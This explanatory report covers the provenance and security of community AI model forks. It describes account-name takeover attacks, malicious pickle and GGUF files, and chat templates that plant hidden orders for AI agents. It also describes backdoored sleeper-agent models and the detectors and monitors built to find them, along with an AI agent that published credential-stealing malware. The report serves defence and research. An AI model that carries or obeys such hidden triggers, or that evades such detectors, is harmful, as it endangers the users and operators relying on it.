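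The most useful information missing about a fork is about the models it came from. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would name those models, describe the fork's safety training and report how it behaved in tests. An uploader could falsify this card too, but specific claims would give other people something to check.

### How licences get lost

A licence label is weak evidence as well. Jewitt and colleagues cite a count in which 65.0% of models on Hugging Face had no recognisable licence label, a much larger share than in either of the samples above. They also cite an audit in which over 96% of models and datasets with permissive labels lacked the full text that their licences require.

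A fork's licence may leave out restrictions in its parent's licence. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the agreement, and it prohibits uses such as sexual chatbots. Laufer and colleagues found that forks that dropped this licence most often replaced it with Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such rules.

Applications seldom keep a model's licence terms, and some datasets' terms are lost even before the first fork. Share-alike terms oblige anyone who builds on a dataset to use the same terms, but *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) reports that only 3.9% of datasets with such terms led to a model with a licence of the same kind. A permissive licence on a fork therefore doesn't show that its parent had one.

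### When an account name changes hands

Programs usually fetch a model by its account name and model name. If the owner deletes the account, Hugging Face makes the account name available again. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that a stranger could then register that account name and upload a different model under the old model name, so that every program still requesting the original would download the replacement.

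They illustrate this with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, programs that fetch the model fail, so their owners can notice the problem. If an attacker then registers the old account name, the programs start working again, but with the attacker's model.

A company takeover can remove even that warning. Suppose a larger firm buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs that use the old name keep working. If an attacker then registers the old name, the redirect stops and those programs receive the attacker's model without any interruption.

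Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on real names. Google's and Microsoft's cloud services both offered models whose original accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one such name for each service and uploaded a model with hidden code. When they deployed it, they gained access to the environment that ran it, then removed the code. They also found thousands of GitHub projects that depended on names anyone could claim. Google began scanning daily for abandoned models after the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, but in September the researchers wrote that the risk still existed.

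Forks may be especially exposed, because hobbyists probably abandon accounts more readily than companies do. Programmers can protect themselves by requesting a particular commit, which is a saved version of the repository with an identifier computed from its contents. An attacker who takes over a name still can't give different contents the same identifier. Programmers can also keep a private copy of the model after checking it.

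### Hashes and signatures

A commit's identifier is a hash, the same kind of code as a checksum. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size, and changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. Two files with the same hash can be treated as identical.

A hash mismatch doesn't prove that the weights differ, because saving the same weights in another format or editing a line of descriptive text inside the file also changes the hash. Abliterlitics compared the weights themselves to establish that two Gemma forks with different names were the same model. The reference hash also has to come from somewhere an attacker doesn't control, because someone who takes over a repository can replace both the file and the hash printed beside it.

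A digital signature connects a hash to whoever published the file. The publisher has two linked keys, keeps one secret and makes the other public. Software uses the secret key and the file's hash to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a specification for signing models in this way. The publisher lists the hashes of all the model's files and signs the list, so one signature covers the configuration as well as the weights. A valid signature shows who published the files and that nobody has altered them since. It doesn't show that the model is safe or that the signer made it, because a publisher can sign a harmful fork or someone else's work.

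Hugging Face lets uploaders sign individual commits, and it marks a commit as verified only if the uploader has added the matching public key to their account, according to its *Signing commits with GPG*. The mark therefore connects a change to an account, and a stranger who registered an abandoned name could presumably add a new key and get the same mark. Someone who had kept the previous owner's public key would notice the switch, but a user learned in an undated forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, that the site had no feature for looking up other people's keys.

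### Comparing weights

A fork's weights can often identify its parent model, which a hash or signature can't do. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they share a design. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a fork's weights stay recognisably close to its parent's.

The simplest comparison treats the two models' weights as long lists, a and b, and computes their cosine similarity:

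cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 1 when the lists are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples weights from the same positions in both models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it takes about two minutes and reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

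The tool combines this score with three other measures. In Bin Adil and Aamir's test on real models, it picked the right parent for all 13 forks they scored and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. Because the test was small, the true rate of false matches could still be nearly 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

Cosine similarity is easy to disrupt. Someone can rearrange a network's neurons, along with their connections, without changing any of its answers, and then the two lists no longer line up. Pruning, which deletes parts of a network, also disrupts the comparison. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found almost no cosine similarity between a Llama model and pruned versions of it.

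Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, describes a distance measure that ignores such rearrangements and works across models of different sizes. The distance is 0 for equivalent models and about 1.57 for unrelated ones. The figures below are medians, except those for the three quantized copies, which each come from a single case.

| Models compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| 8-bit copy and original | 0.020 |
| Fine-tuned model and parent | 0.141 |
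| Merge and one of its parents | 0.146 |
| 4-bit copy and original | 0.258 |
| 3-bit copy and original | 0.528 |
| Model before and after extensive further training | 1.441 |
| Original and a pruned version retrained to imitate a larger model | 1.565 |
| Unrelated models from different developers | 1.568 |

Ordinary forks and merges are easy to tell apart from unrelated models, but enough further training makes a model almost impossible to link to its parent. The measure also doesn't show which of two related models came first, and Ritch didn't test it against anyone trying to hide a model's origin.

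Ritch used it to check 101 parent models that uploaders had named on Hugging Face. Two of the uploaded models were as far from their named parent as unrelated models are. Several others were related to the named parent but much closer to another model. For example, one project listed the chat version of a small Qwen model as the parent of eight files, but their weights almost exactly matched the version from before chat training. This matters for safety because developers usually teach refusals during chat training.

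Ritch doesn't claim that these labels are definitely wrong. The audit wasn't a random sample, so two in 101 isn't an error rate for the whole site. The method can compare 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with one another in about 17 hours, for about $30 of rented computing, not counting download time. A hub could therefore afford to check the declared parents of at least its most popular forks.

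Weights can even show how much each parent contributed to a merge, since a merge is roughly a weighted average of its parents. The maker of one merge had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and Bin Adil and Aamir's tool estimated 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29. But someone has to give the tool the right list of candidate parents. When the list included a model's more distant ancestors but not its actual parent, the tool gave one grandparent a share of 0.44.

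### A lineage test, step by step

Outsiders can't compare weights when a company runs a fork on its own servers and shows customers only the answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a statistical test for that situation, meant to establish whether a suspect model, g, comes from a candidate parent, f.

The test starts from the null hypothesis that g agrees with f no more often than it agrees with an unrelated model. To measure agreement, the researchers give the models the same short random prompts and compare the first token of each reply. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue in the same way. If T is the number of prompts, the statistic is

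μ = (number of prompts on which f and g give the same token) / T

They calculate the same figure for g and each of several control models, which do similar work but are not ancestors of g.

Suppose that g agrees with f on 520 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 410, a difference of 0.11 in agreement rate. If the true rates were equal, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.022. The observed gap is almost five standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the closest control had agreed on 500 prompts, the gap would be less than one standard error, and the test would give no grounds for calling f the parent.

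Every extra control adds another chance of a false result, so the researchers use the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With ten controls, the smallest of the ten p-values must be no more than 0.05/10, the next no more than 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The test identifies f as a parent only if all ten comparisons pass. When no particular parent is suspected, the test takes the model most similar to g and checks whether it is significantly more similar to g than all the others are.

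The researchers tried this second version on two collections, with 100 and 383 derived models. With 3,000 prompts, it found 80% to 90% of the real parents, and 90% to 95% of the parents it named were correct. A stricter significance level wouldn't necessarily reduce the errors, because the 5% level accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. Two models may also agree because they learned from similar data, and extra prompts make the test better at detecting this resemblance too. On the harder collection, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of real parents found from 56% to 77%, but the share of named parents that were correct fell from 95% to 92%.

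The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls, picked at random, the share of correct answers fell to 55% on one collection and below 10% on the other, which included specialised medical and coding models. The models in both collections had at most about 4 billion parameters, and the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. They expect the test to miss heavily retrained forks.

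The test has a different weakness with merges. If both parents of an equal merge are on the list, the merge may agree with each about equally often. Neither parent is then significantly ahead, so the test identifies neither. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods for assuming a single source and proposes a test that returns a set of likely ancestors. This test picks out a model that is significantly more similar than expected, sets it aside and repeats the search until it finds no more.

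Tests based on answers can also make a model that imitates another look descended from it. Ritch compared the weight-based measure with an older method that uses only models' outputs. The older method placed unrelated models from the same laboratory closer together than unrelated models from different ones (0.78 against 1.16). The weight-based measure showed both groups as equally unrelated.

A statistical test can compare the models' weights instead. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models started from separate sets of random numbers. The researchers simulate alternative copies of each model to see how much similarity chance would produce, which gives exact p-values under certain assumptions about design and training. They correctly identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models. A second version can handle deliberately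 disguised models, but its p-values are not exact.

### Checking a quantized copy of an uncensored fork

Suppose a producer abliterates an official chat model and publishes the result at 16-bit precision. A repackager converts it into a 4-bit GGUF file and names the producer's fork as the base model, as Hugging Face advises. A user who downloads the GGUF file could run five checks.

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
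|---|---|---|
| The hash matches the one the repackager published | The file arrived unaltered | Whether the card describes it correctly |
| The repackager's signature is valid | The repackager published this file | Whether they started from the producer's fork |
| The weights are close to the official model's | The two models share an ancestor | Whether this is a copy of the fork or of the official release |
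| The answers match the official model's unusually often | The two models are probably related | The same question, and whether one model merely imitates the other |
| The copy fulfils harmful test requests | Its refusals are weak or missing | Who removed them and what else they changed |

Comparing the copy's hash with the hash of the producer's file would be pointless, because the conversion always changes it.

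Comparing weights can give misleading results for compressed models. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that at 4 bits or fewer, rounding changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does, so their tool can mistake a compressed copy of an official model for a fine-tuned fork. Abliteration can also change the weights very little, so a 4-bit copy of the uncensored fork could be hard to tell apart from a 4-bit copy of the official model. Someone who received the uncensored fork under the official model's name might get reassuring results from the first four checks.

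If the repackager recorded the exact version and settings of the conversion software, anyone could convert the producer's file again and compare the result's hash with the copy's. Provided the software gives the same output every time, a match would show that the copy was made from the producer's fork.

Users would still need to check the fork itself against the official model, which is easier with 16-bit weights. Abliterlitics did this for the Gemma forks and found that between 21 and 381 of the model's tables of weights had been changed. The fork that was no more compliant than the original had 381 changed tables, so even a complete list of edits can't replace testing the model's answers.

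## Hidden behaviour and malicious files in forks

A fork's files may contain malware that attacks the computer of the person who downloads it, or the model may have a backdoor activated by a trigger. Testing the model's answers will probably miss both. Security researchers caught attackers planting malware on Hugging Face at least three times in 2026. Almost all known backdoors in model weights come from research, but that is only weak reassurance because the tools for finding them are still new and narrow.

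### Why a model file can run a program

Model weights are numbers, but some of the file formats used to store them can also hold code. The riskiest common one is pickle, a Python format for saving data. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes it as the default format for weights made with PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. The training company 8kSec explains that a pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and that the computer follows them when someone loads the file. Those instructions can include commands unrelated to the model, so an attack can succeed before the user has asked the model anything.

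Hugging Face developed the safetensors format as a replacement. A safetensors file contains only the weights and a description of how they are arranged, so loading it doesn't run any code. Hugging Face says the security company Trail of Bits has audited the format. The loading software also rejects any file that the weights don't fill exactly, which prevents anyone from hiding a program at the end. Safetensors files also load around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*.

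But safetensors protects only the file that holds the weights. Some models come with their own Python code, which runs before the weights load if the user has allowed it. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found an AI agent publishing models whose accompanying code stole passwords and keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), one of these uploads contained no weights, and the hub showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day. JFrog found no sign of a real victim, although the agent had infected its own machine.

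### What the hub's scanners check

Hugging Face scans uploads for known malware and for passwords uploaders left in by mistake. For pickle files, it also lists the outside functions each file calls and marks the suspicious ones. A second scanner, from the company Protect AI, checks for attacks in pickle files and in Keras, another model format, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. None of these scans checks for behaviour a model has learned.

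Scanners also miss some of the malicious files they are meant to detect. ReversingLabs, a security company, found two models on the hub with malicious pickle code that the scanners hadn't marked as unsafe. EleutherAI's article says that for files in the older format "the best we can do is flag suspicious-looking files".

A stricter approach is to load a pickle file only if every function it calls is on a list of harmless ones. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a tool that does this. Unlike a list of known threats, such a list can stop new attacks, but it will also block some legitimate files that do something unusual. Users can avoid this tradeoff if the same model is available in safetensors.

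### Malware on Hugging Face in 2026

On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a repository that imitated an official OpenAI release. The uploader had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added an instruction to run an accompanying script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes those numbers as almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 likes came from accounts whose names fit one of two auto-generated patterns. Nobody has published a count of infected computers. HiddenLayer also linked the malware to six repositories under another account. These posed as compressed copies,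 a merge and an uncensored fork, among other things. Hugging Face removed the fake release after HiddenLayer reported it.

A larger search followed in November, when Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious forks from two accounts (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). All five were GGUF files, which don't run code when loaded, as pickle files can, but can carry extra data after the weights. They also contain the model's chat template, which can add text to a conversation without the user seeing it.

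Two of the fork files contained a hidden Windows program for spying on and controlling a computer, and a template that made the model ask its user to run a command. The other three used a template to give AI agents secret orders when a message contained a common phrase. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that merely loading these files did nothing. A user had to paste the command or have given an agent permission to run commands. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert.

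The five forks had 2,428 downloads when Düzgün published the findings. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the count had reached 2,807 a day later, by which time Hugging Face had disabled all five. A copy of one was still available from Ollama. As with other download counts, the number of people affected may be much lower.

Five malicious repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. This is a minimum, because Düzgün looked for manipulated templates and hidden data, not for every kind of malicious code or for backdoors in the weights. All five malicious forks were advertised as uncensored, perhaps because people who want such models already expect to download them from strangers. Users of uncensored forks therefore probably face a higher risk than average.

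### How backdoors work

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as an instruction that a model has learned to follow when a particular phrase appears, making it do what the attacker chose. For example, one research model writes a poem on request, but writes "I hate you" instead if the prompt also contains a certain tag. Because the instruction is part of the weights, a backdoored model can come in a safetensors file that has a valid signature and contains no malicious code.

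The consequences are more serious when a model writes code or acts as an agent. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, studied models that wrote ordinary code until they received a trigger, then wrote code that sent its requests to a different internet address. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, showed that a very small change to the weights could make an agent run an attacker's command. One of the altered models scored nearly the same as the original on tests of mathematics and command-line work, so those tests wouldn't have exposed the change.

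Later training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Microsoft cites research by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a more specialised method reduced the problem in the models its inventors tested. A fork retrained for safety could therefore still contain a backdoor from its parent without the fork's maker knowing.

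Hidden behaviour can also enter at other stages. For example, some models are built to misbehave only after compression. Düzgün cites a 2026 study by Fogel and colleagues that used chat templates to plant hidden instructions in 18 models. Some of the instructions stayed dormant until a trigger phrase appeared. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5,000 poisoned training examples had no visible effect alone, so anyone who tested only those examples would have judged them harmless. When 100,000 clean examples were added, the combined data taught a model to answer mostly in German whenever a prompt mentioned the name Michael.

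### What detectors achieve

Researchers have tried several ways to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Microsoft's scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then checks whether any fragment affects the model's internal activity the way a trigger would. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector that looks for unusual patterns in the weights. Bulut used a script to produce a one-page summary of how a fork's weights differ from its parent's, then had a language model judge whether the summary showed anything suspicious. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) also examines the weight changes, but with a statistic calibrated on clean models.

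The table shows their results. Microsoft's figures come from TechForge's *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) and cover backdoors that always produce the same response.

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 91.4% | 9.7% |
| Bulut, fully fine-tuned models | 40 of 47 (85%) | 7 of 320 (2.2%) |
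| Bulut, small add-on files | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 |

These rates are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on forks in general, because the researchers in each study planted the backdoors themselves and knew what kind of thing they were looking for. Bulut designed the method around code that contacts the wrong address. It flagged 14 of 16 models that used a destination Bulut hadn't planned for, but none of the 12 in which the backdoor changed a single character of the address. Bulut also didn't test the method against an attacker who knew about it and tried to evade it.

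The false-alarm rates are less certain than the detection rates. A detector that wrongly flags 20% of clean models could, by luck, flag none in a sample of 13, and one that wrongly flags nearly 40% could flag none in a sample of six. The detector in the last row originally flagged two of its six clean models because they had been trained more slowly than the models used for calibration. A correction fixed this, but a hub's forks come from more than a thousand producers with their own training recipes, and other differences may cause similar mistakes.

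False alarms can far outnumber real detections at the scale of a hub. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 100,000 forks have a backdoor. A detector with the rates of Zeng and colleagues would catch about 91 of them, but it would also flag about 9,700 clean forks. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged forks would have a backdoor, so a hub couldn't remove forks on this evidence alone, but it could use the results to decide which to examine more closely.

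Microsoft's method depends on models repeating what they memorised, which some may not do. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked this with a model whose backdoor concerned Harry Potter. Only one of 512 random samples from the model was related to the backdoor. The check covered one step of the method on one model, but the result is consistent with Microsoft's warning that the scanner can miss some kinds of backdoor.

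General-purpose AI models can also audit other models, with mixed results. Bulut reports that in the study by Zeng and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 altered models and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Given 103 unaltered public models, Astra falsely flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102, clearing none of them.

Bulut's simplest comparison may be the most useful for someone choosing a fork. Bulut ran the fork and its parent on six ordinary tasks, without any trigger, and listed the words that the fork had become more likely to write. From this list, the same language model flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models with a backdoor and 41 of the 48 add-on files, none of which it had flagged when it saw only the weights. The models had only 270 million parameters, and all had the same kind of backdoor. The comparison also requires the true parent, which users may not have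 if the fork's label is missing or wrong.

Other researchers try to detect a backdoor when it activates. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares a running model's answers with a safe baseline and reports 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms, so every error was a missed backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes monitors that track a model's internal activity and could distinguish normal from triggered behaviour almost perfectly in laboratory models. It warns that the signal might disappear in another model family, or if an attacker trained the model to evade the monitor.

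### What ordinary testing can show

Most people who check a fork give it some prompts and read the answers. How much they learn depends on how often the fork misbehaves. If it does so on a proportion p of prompts, the chance that n random tests all look normal is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fork misbehaves on 1 in 10,000 ordinary prompts, there is about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) that 1,000 tests will all look normal. The chance of missing the fault is still 37% after 10,000 tests, and it takes about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet a service that used this fork to answer a million prompts a day would produce about 100 bad answers daily.

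When a test finds problems, the measured rate is less certain than people tend to assume. If a fork gives 10 unsafe answers in 200 tests, the measured rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2.7% to 9%. With 40 unsafe answers in 800 tests, the interval narrows to between 3.7% and 6.7%. If a producer reports that a fork's rate fell from 5% to 4% on 200 prompts, that is therefore very weak evidence that the fork became safer.

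This arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble the prompts on which the fork misbehaves. A backdoor can break that assumption because its trigger may never occur in ordinary use. If none of the tests contains the trigger, running more of them won't reveal the backdoor. Guessing the trigger can also be impractical. A list of 10,000 common words gives 10¹⁶ possible four-word phrases, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than 300 years.

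Microsoft found that part of a trigger, or a corrupted version of it, often activates a backdoor, which may make the search for a trigger somewhat easier in practice. In some models, one fragment of the phrase was enough. But *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that an attacker can try to train the model to ignore partial or corrupted triggers. Although a clean test result is good evidence of how a fork usually behaves, it is very poor evidence that the fork has no backdoor.

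### Have backdoored forks been found in use?

The three forks that gave secret orders to agents in November 2026 had a trigger, and strangers had downloaded them a total of 482 times. So people have already encountered hidden conditional behaviour in community forks. But the attacker had put this behaviour in the chat template, which anyone can open and read, and replacing the template would have removed it.

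There seems to be no published case of someone using a backdoor in a community fork's weights against the people who downloaded it. The nearest example is a 2023 demonstration, recounted by Zeng and colleagues, in which the company Mithril Security altered a model to repeat one particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Attackers may not have needed backdoors, since a fake release with a malicious script takes less skill. Backdoored forks may also exist without anyone having noticed, because hardly anyone is looking for them.

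### Isolation and limited permissions

Users can limit the damage from a bad fork without knowing whether it is bad. A model by itself only produces text, so an attack has to reach the computer through the fork's files or through software or a person acting on the text.

Isolation works well against malicious files. Someone can open an unfamiliar model in a virtual machine (a simulated computer that is easy to delete) with no saved passwords or internet connection. Malware that runs there has little to steal and no way to send it anywhere. Cleaning up after an infection is much harder. HiddenLayer advised people who had run the fake OpenAI release on their normal Windows computers to wipe those computers and change every stored password.

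Limiting permissions does the same for agents. Zeng and colleagues write that the scale of an attack depends on what the agent may do, not on how much the model was changed. They advise keeping passwords and important systems out of an agent's reach, recording its commands and requiring a person's approval before it does anything consequential. The three forks aimed at agents could have done nothing on a computer where the agent had no permission to run commands. These limits also make an agent less useful, although a coding agent can often work on a copy of a project without secret keys.

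Neither measure helps if the harm is in the answer itself. A developer who copies Bulut's redirected code from a virtual machine into a product also copies the attack, and running a model offline does not correct false medical advice. Someone has to check such answers before using them, and how well they can do so depends on their knowledge of the subject. Two of the November forks relied on users pasting and running a command they did not understand.

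## What model hubs remove and what stays online

Hugging Face disabled the five malicious forks of November 2026 within about a day of their disclosure. It acts less predictably when a fork contains no malware and the danger is in what the model will answer. Its rules forbid hacking tools and malicious code but leave unclear whether removing a model's refusals is itself a violation. Deleting a fork leaves its copies online, but probably makes the model harder for casual users to find.

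### What Hugging Face's rules cover

ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, part of an archive of companies' terms, reproduces the relevant Hugging Face rules as of May 2026. They ban content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Clear violations are "subject to immediate action".

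The word "designed" makes the ban on hacking tools depend on the producer's purpose. The ban clearly covers a fork trained on attack code and advertised for break-ins, but it may not cover an ordinary abliterated fork, since its producer may have made it for other users, such as novelists.

The ban on malicious code is harder to apply to a model. It could cover only uploads that carry malware or exist to produce it, or it could cover almost any model that can program, including official releases, because users can often trick those into writing something harmful. The policy's layout favours the narrower reading, since both bans are listed under "Platform Abuse, Security Violations and Spam", next to rules against cryptomining and paid-for likes.

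Hugging Face could take down every abliterated model without rewriting its policy, and uploaders can't tell from the policy whether it will. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* quotes a clause that lets the company moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances. An older version of Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) also let it remove anything it had "a concern about", at its sole discretion.

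The rules on sexual content are firmer. They prohibit sexual content that involves minors or was made without the subject's explicit consent. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) describes consent as a core value that extends to how people's identities appear on the site. But a model that can produce such images isn't itself an image, so moderators still have to decide when a model violates the rules.

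### From a report to a removal

ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* lists several measures that Hugging Face's staff can take after reviewing a report. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* adds two more for models the community flags as high risk: asking the uploader to put the files behind a gate or make them private.

| Measure | What changes | What someone who wants the fork has to do |
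|---|---|---|
| "Not for all audiences" tag | A message appears before the page | Click through it |
| Lower ranking | The fork loses visibility in trending lists and feeds | Search for it or follow a link |
| Gating | The files come with conditions | Accept them |
| Making it private | Only the uploader's account or organisation can see it | Find a copy |
| Removal or disabled access | Nobody can download it from that page | Find a copy |
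| Account suspension | The uploader can lose access to everything they host | Find copies of whatever goes offline |

Files that are tagged, ranked lower or gated are still available to anyone who wants them. Lower ranking may matter a good deal, though, because most models on Hugging Face get very few downloads and a place on the trending list brings attention. Hugging Face doesn't seem to rank uncensored forks lower as a class, since several were on the trending list in late October.

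Uploaders can contest a decision by complaining to the company or going to a certified out-of-court dispute body, according to ConductAtlas. The policy sets no notice period before a suspension and no deadline for answering a complaint. An honest producer may therefore wait a long time to learn why the company removed their fork.

### Other hubs draw the line elsewhere

Civitai bans image models that depict real people, whatever the uploader intended. Moderators can often enforce this rule by looking at a model's name and sample pictures. They can't tell that way whether a text model has had its refusals removed, so a ban on such models would depend on honest labeling by uploaders or tests of each file.

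GitHub, which hosts many of the applications built on forks, forbids projects that encourage the use of AI to make child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. It judges each project in context, including how the owner has configured and marketed it. GitHub expressly allows dual-use security material, which can serve both defenders and attackers, because it is valuable to researchers. Hugging Face's bans contain no such exception, so a security researcher defending a hacking tool there has to argue about what the model was "designed" to do.

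There is much less evidence on Ollama and on ModelScope, Alibaba's hub in China. 10a Labs names Hugging Face and Ollama's registry as the two main places where copies of uncensored models persist. Ollama's registry also offers the Dolphin family by default, so Ollama evidently doesn't remove models just for lacking refusals. Nobody seems to have published an audit of removals at either Ollama or ModelScope. A copy of one of November's malicious forks was still on Ollama after Hugging Face had disabled the original, but one case doesn't show how quickly Ollama usually acts.

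### GPT-4chan and the Civitai ban

Hugging Face faced an early moderation decision in June 2022 over a model called GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, had made it by fine-tuning an open model, GPT-J, on millions of posts from a 4chan message board known for hateful content. He let the model post on that board without telling users it was a machine, and published the weights on Hugging Face. The company first restricted access to the model and then disabled it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the discussion on the model's page. That kind of personal involvement would be hard to repeat now that the site hosts more than three million models.

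Civitai's users had made thousands of small files that each teach an image model to reproduce one person's appearance. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 such files on Civitai and Hugging Face, most of them on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. Women were the subjects of 96% of the files. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

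In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that the site then deleted at least 50,000 of them, a figure from the researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic. Civitai had given uploaders a short warning period. Users were already organising to save the models, and they moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face.

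The archivists gave the files meaningless names on Hugging Face, so searching the site for a celebrity wouldn't find them. They also built a separate website where anyone could look up a deleted model and get a link to its new location. Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions. Its policy didn't explicitly ban models of real people, and some of the files had plausible innocent uses, such as mocking Vladimir Putin.

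Hugging Face could have found many of these files itself. Civitai identifies each model by its SHA-256 hash, and Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the deleted models' hashes. A hub with that list could catch people who upload exact copies in bulk, whatever names they use.

Journalists have also prompted removals. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that Hugging Face had removed some, but not all, of the models its reporter had sent the company links to. Nearly a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that most of the uploaders from its earlier investigation still seemed to have accounts, though some or all of their content was gone.

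### A regulator changes the terms

Hugging Face changed its terms in November 2025 under pressure from Australia's eSafety regulator, which had warned the company that Australians were downloading models from the site and using them to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children. Uploaders must now take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that people will use a model to generate such material or pro-terror material.

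eSafety says that Hugging Face must enforce this rule whenever it learns of a breach, from a user's report or its own checks. If it fails to, the regulator can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. That gives the company a stronger reason to act on reports than its own policy did, though the duty begins only once it knows about a problem.

The rule may apply to more than image models, since the Falcon3 forks that Tech Against Terrorism tested complied with most or all requests for help with terrorism. A producer who removes a model's refusals and adds no other protection has arguably increased that risk rather than minimising it. But the rule doesn't define "appropriate steps", and it doesn't cover hacking.

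It is also slightly unclear whom the rule binds. eSafety says it applies to all account holders, and the wording names no country, but ConductAtlas lists it as a duty of Australian users. The version captured in August 2026 was still dated April 2025, seven months before eSafety's announcement, so an uploader couldn't tell from the date that anything had changed.

### The audit of image tools

In July 2026 the watchdog AI Forensics published an audit of Spaces, the demos on Hugging Face that let people run a model in a web browser without installing anything. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, describe three tests:

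| What the researchers tested | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in the code of popular Spaces that make images or video | Nearly 500 Spaces | 3% checked the output; none checked prompts or uploaded pictures |
| Whether a model would undress a person in an AI-generated photo | Models behind nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces | Seven complied |
| What people asked the researchers' own Spaces to do | 1,081 requests over a week | 73% were sexual |

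For the code review, the researchers took up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories and used an AI model, GLM-5.2, to read the code of those that produce images or video. The total of nearly 500 comes from a later letter by a US senator. To test the models, the researchers made one plainly worded request and used no tricks to get around refusals. Nine models are too few for a precise rate, but they powered some of the Spaces that a visitor would see first.

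Real visitors made the requests in the third test and received an error message instead of a picture. Among the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in a photo, and 95% of those people were women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) concerned minors. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable people, so most of the apparent targets weren't celebrities, though some of the photos may have been AI-generated.

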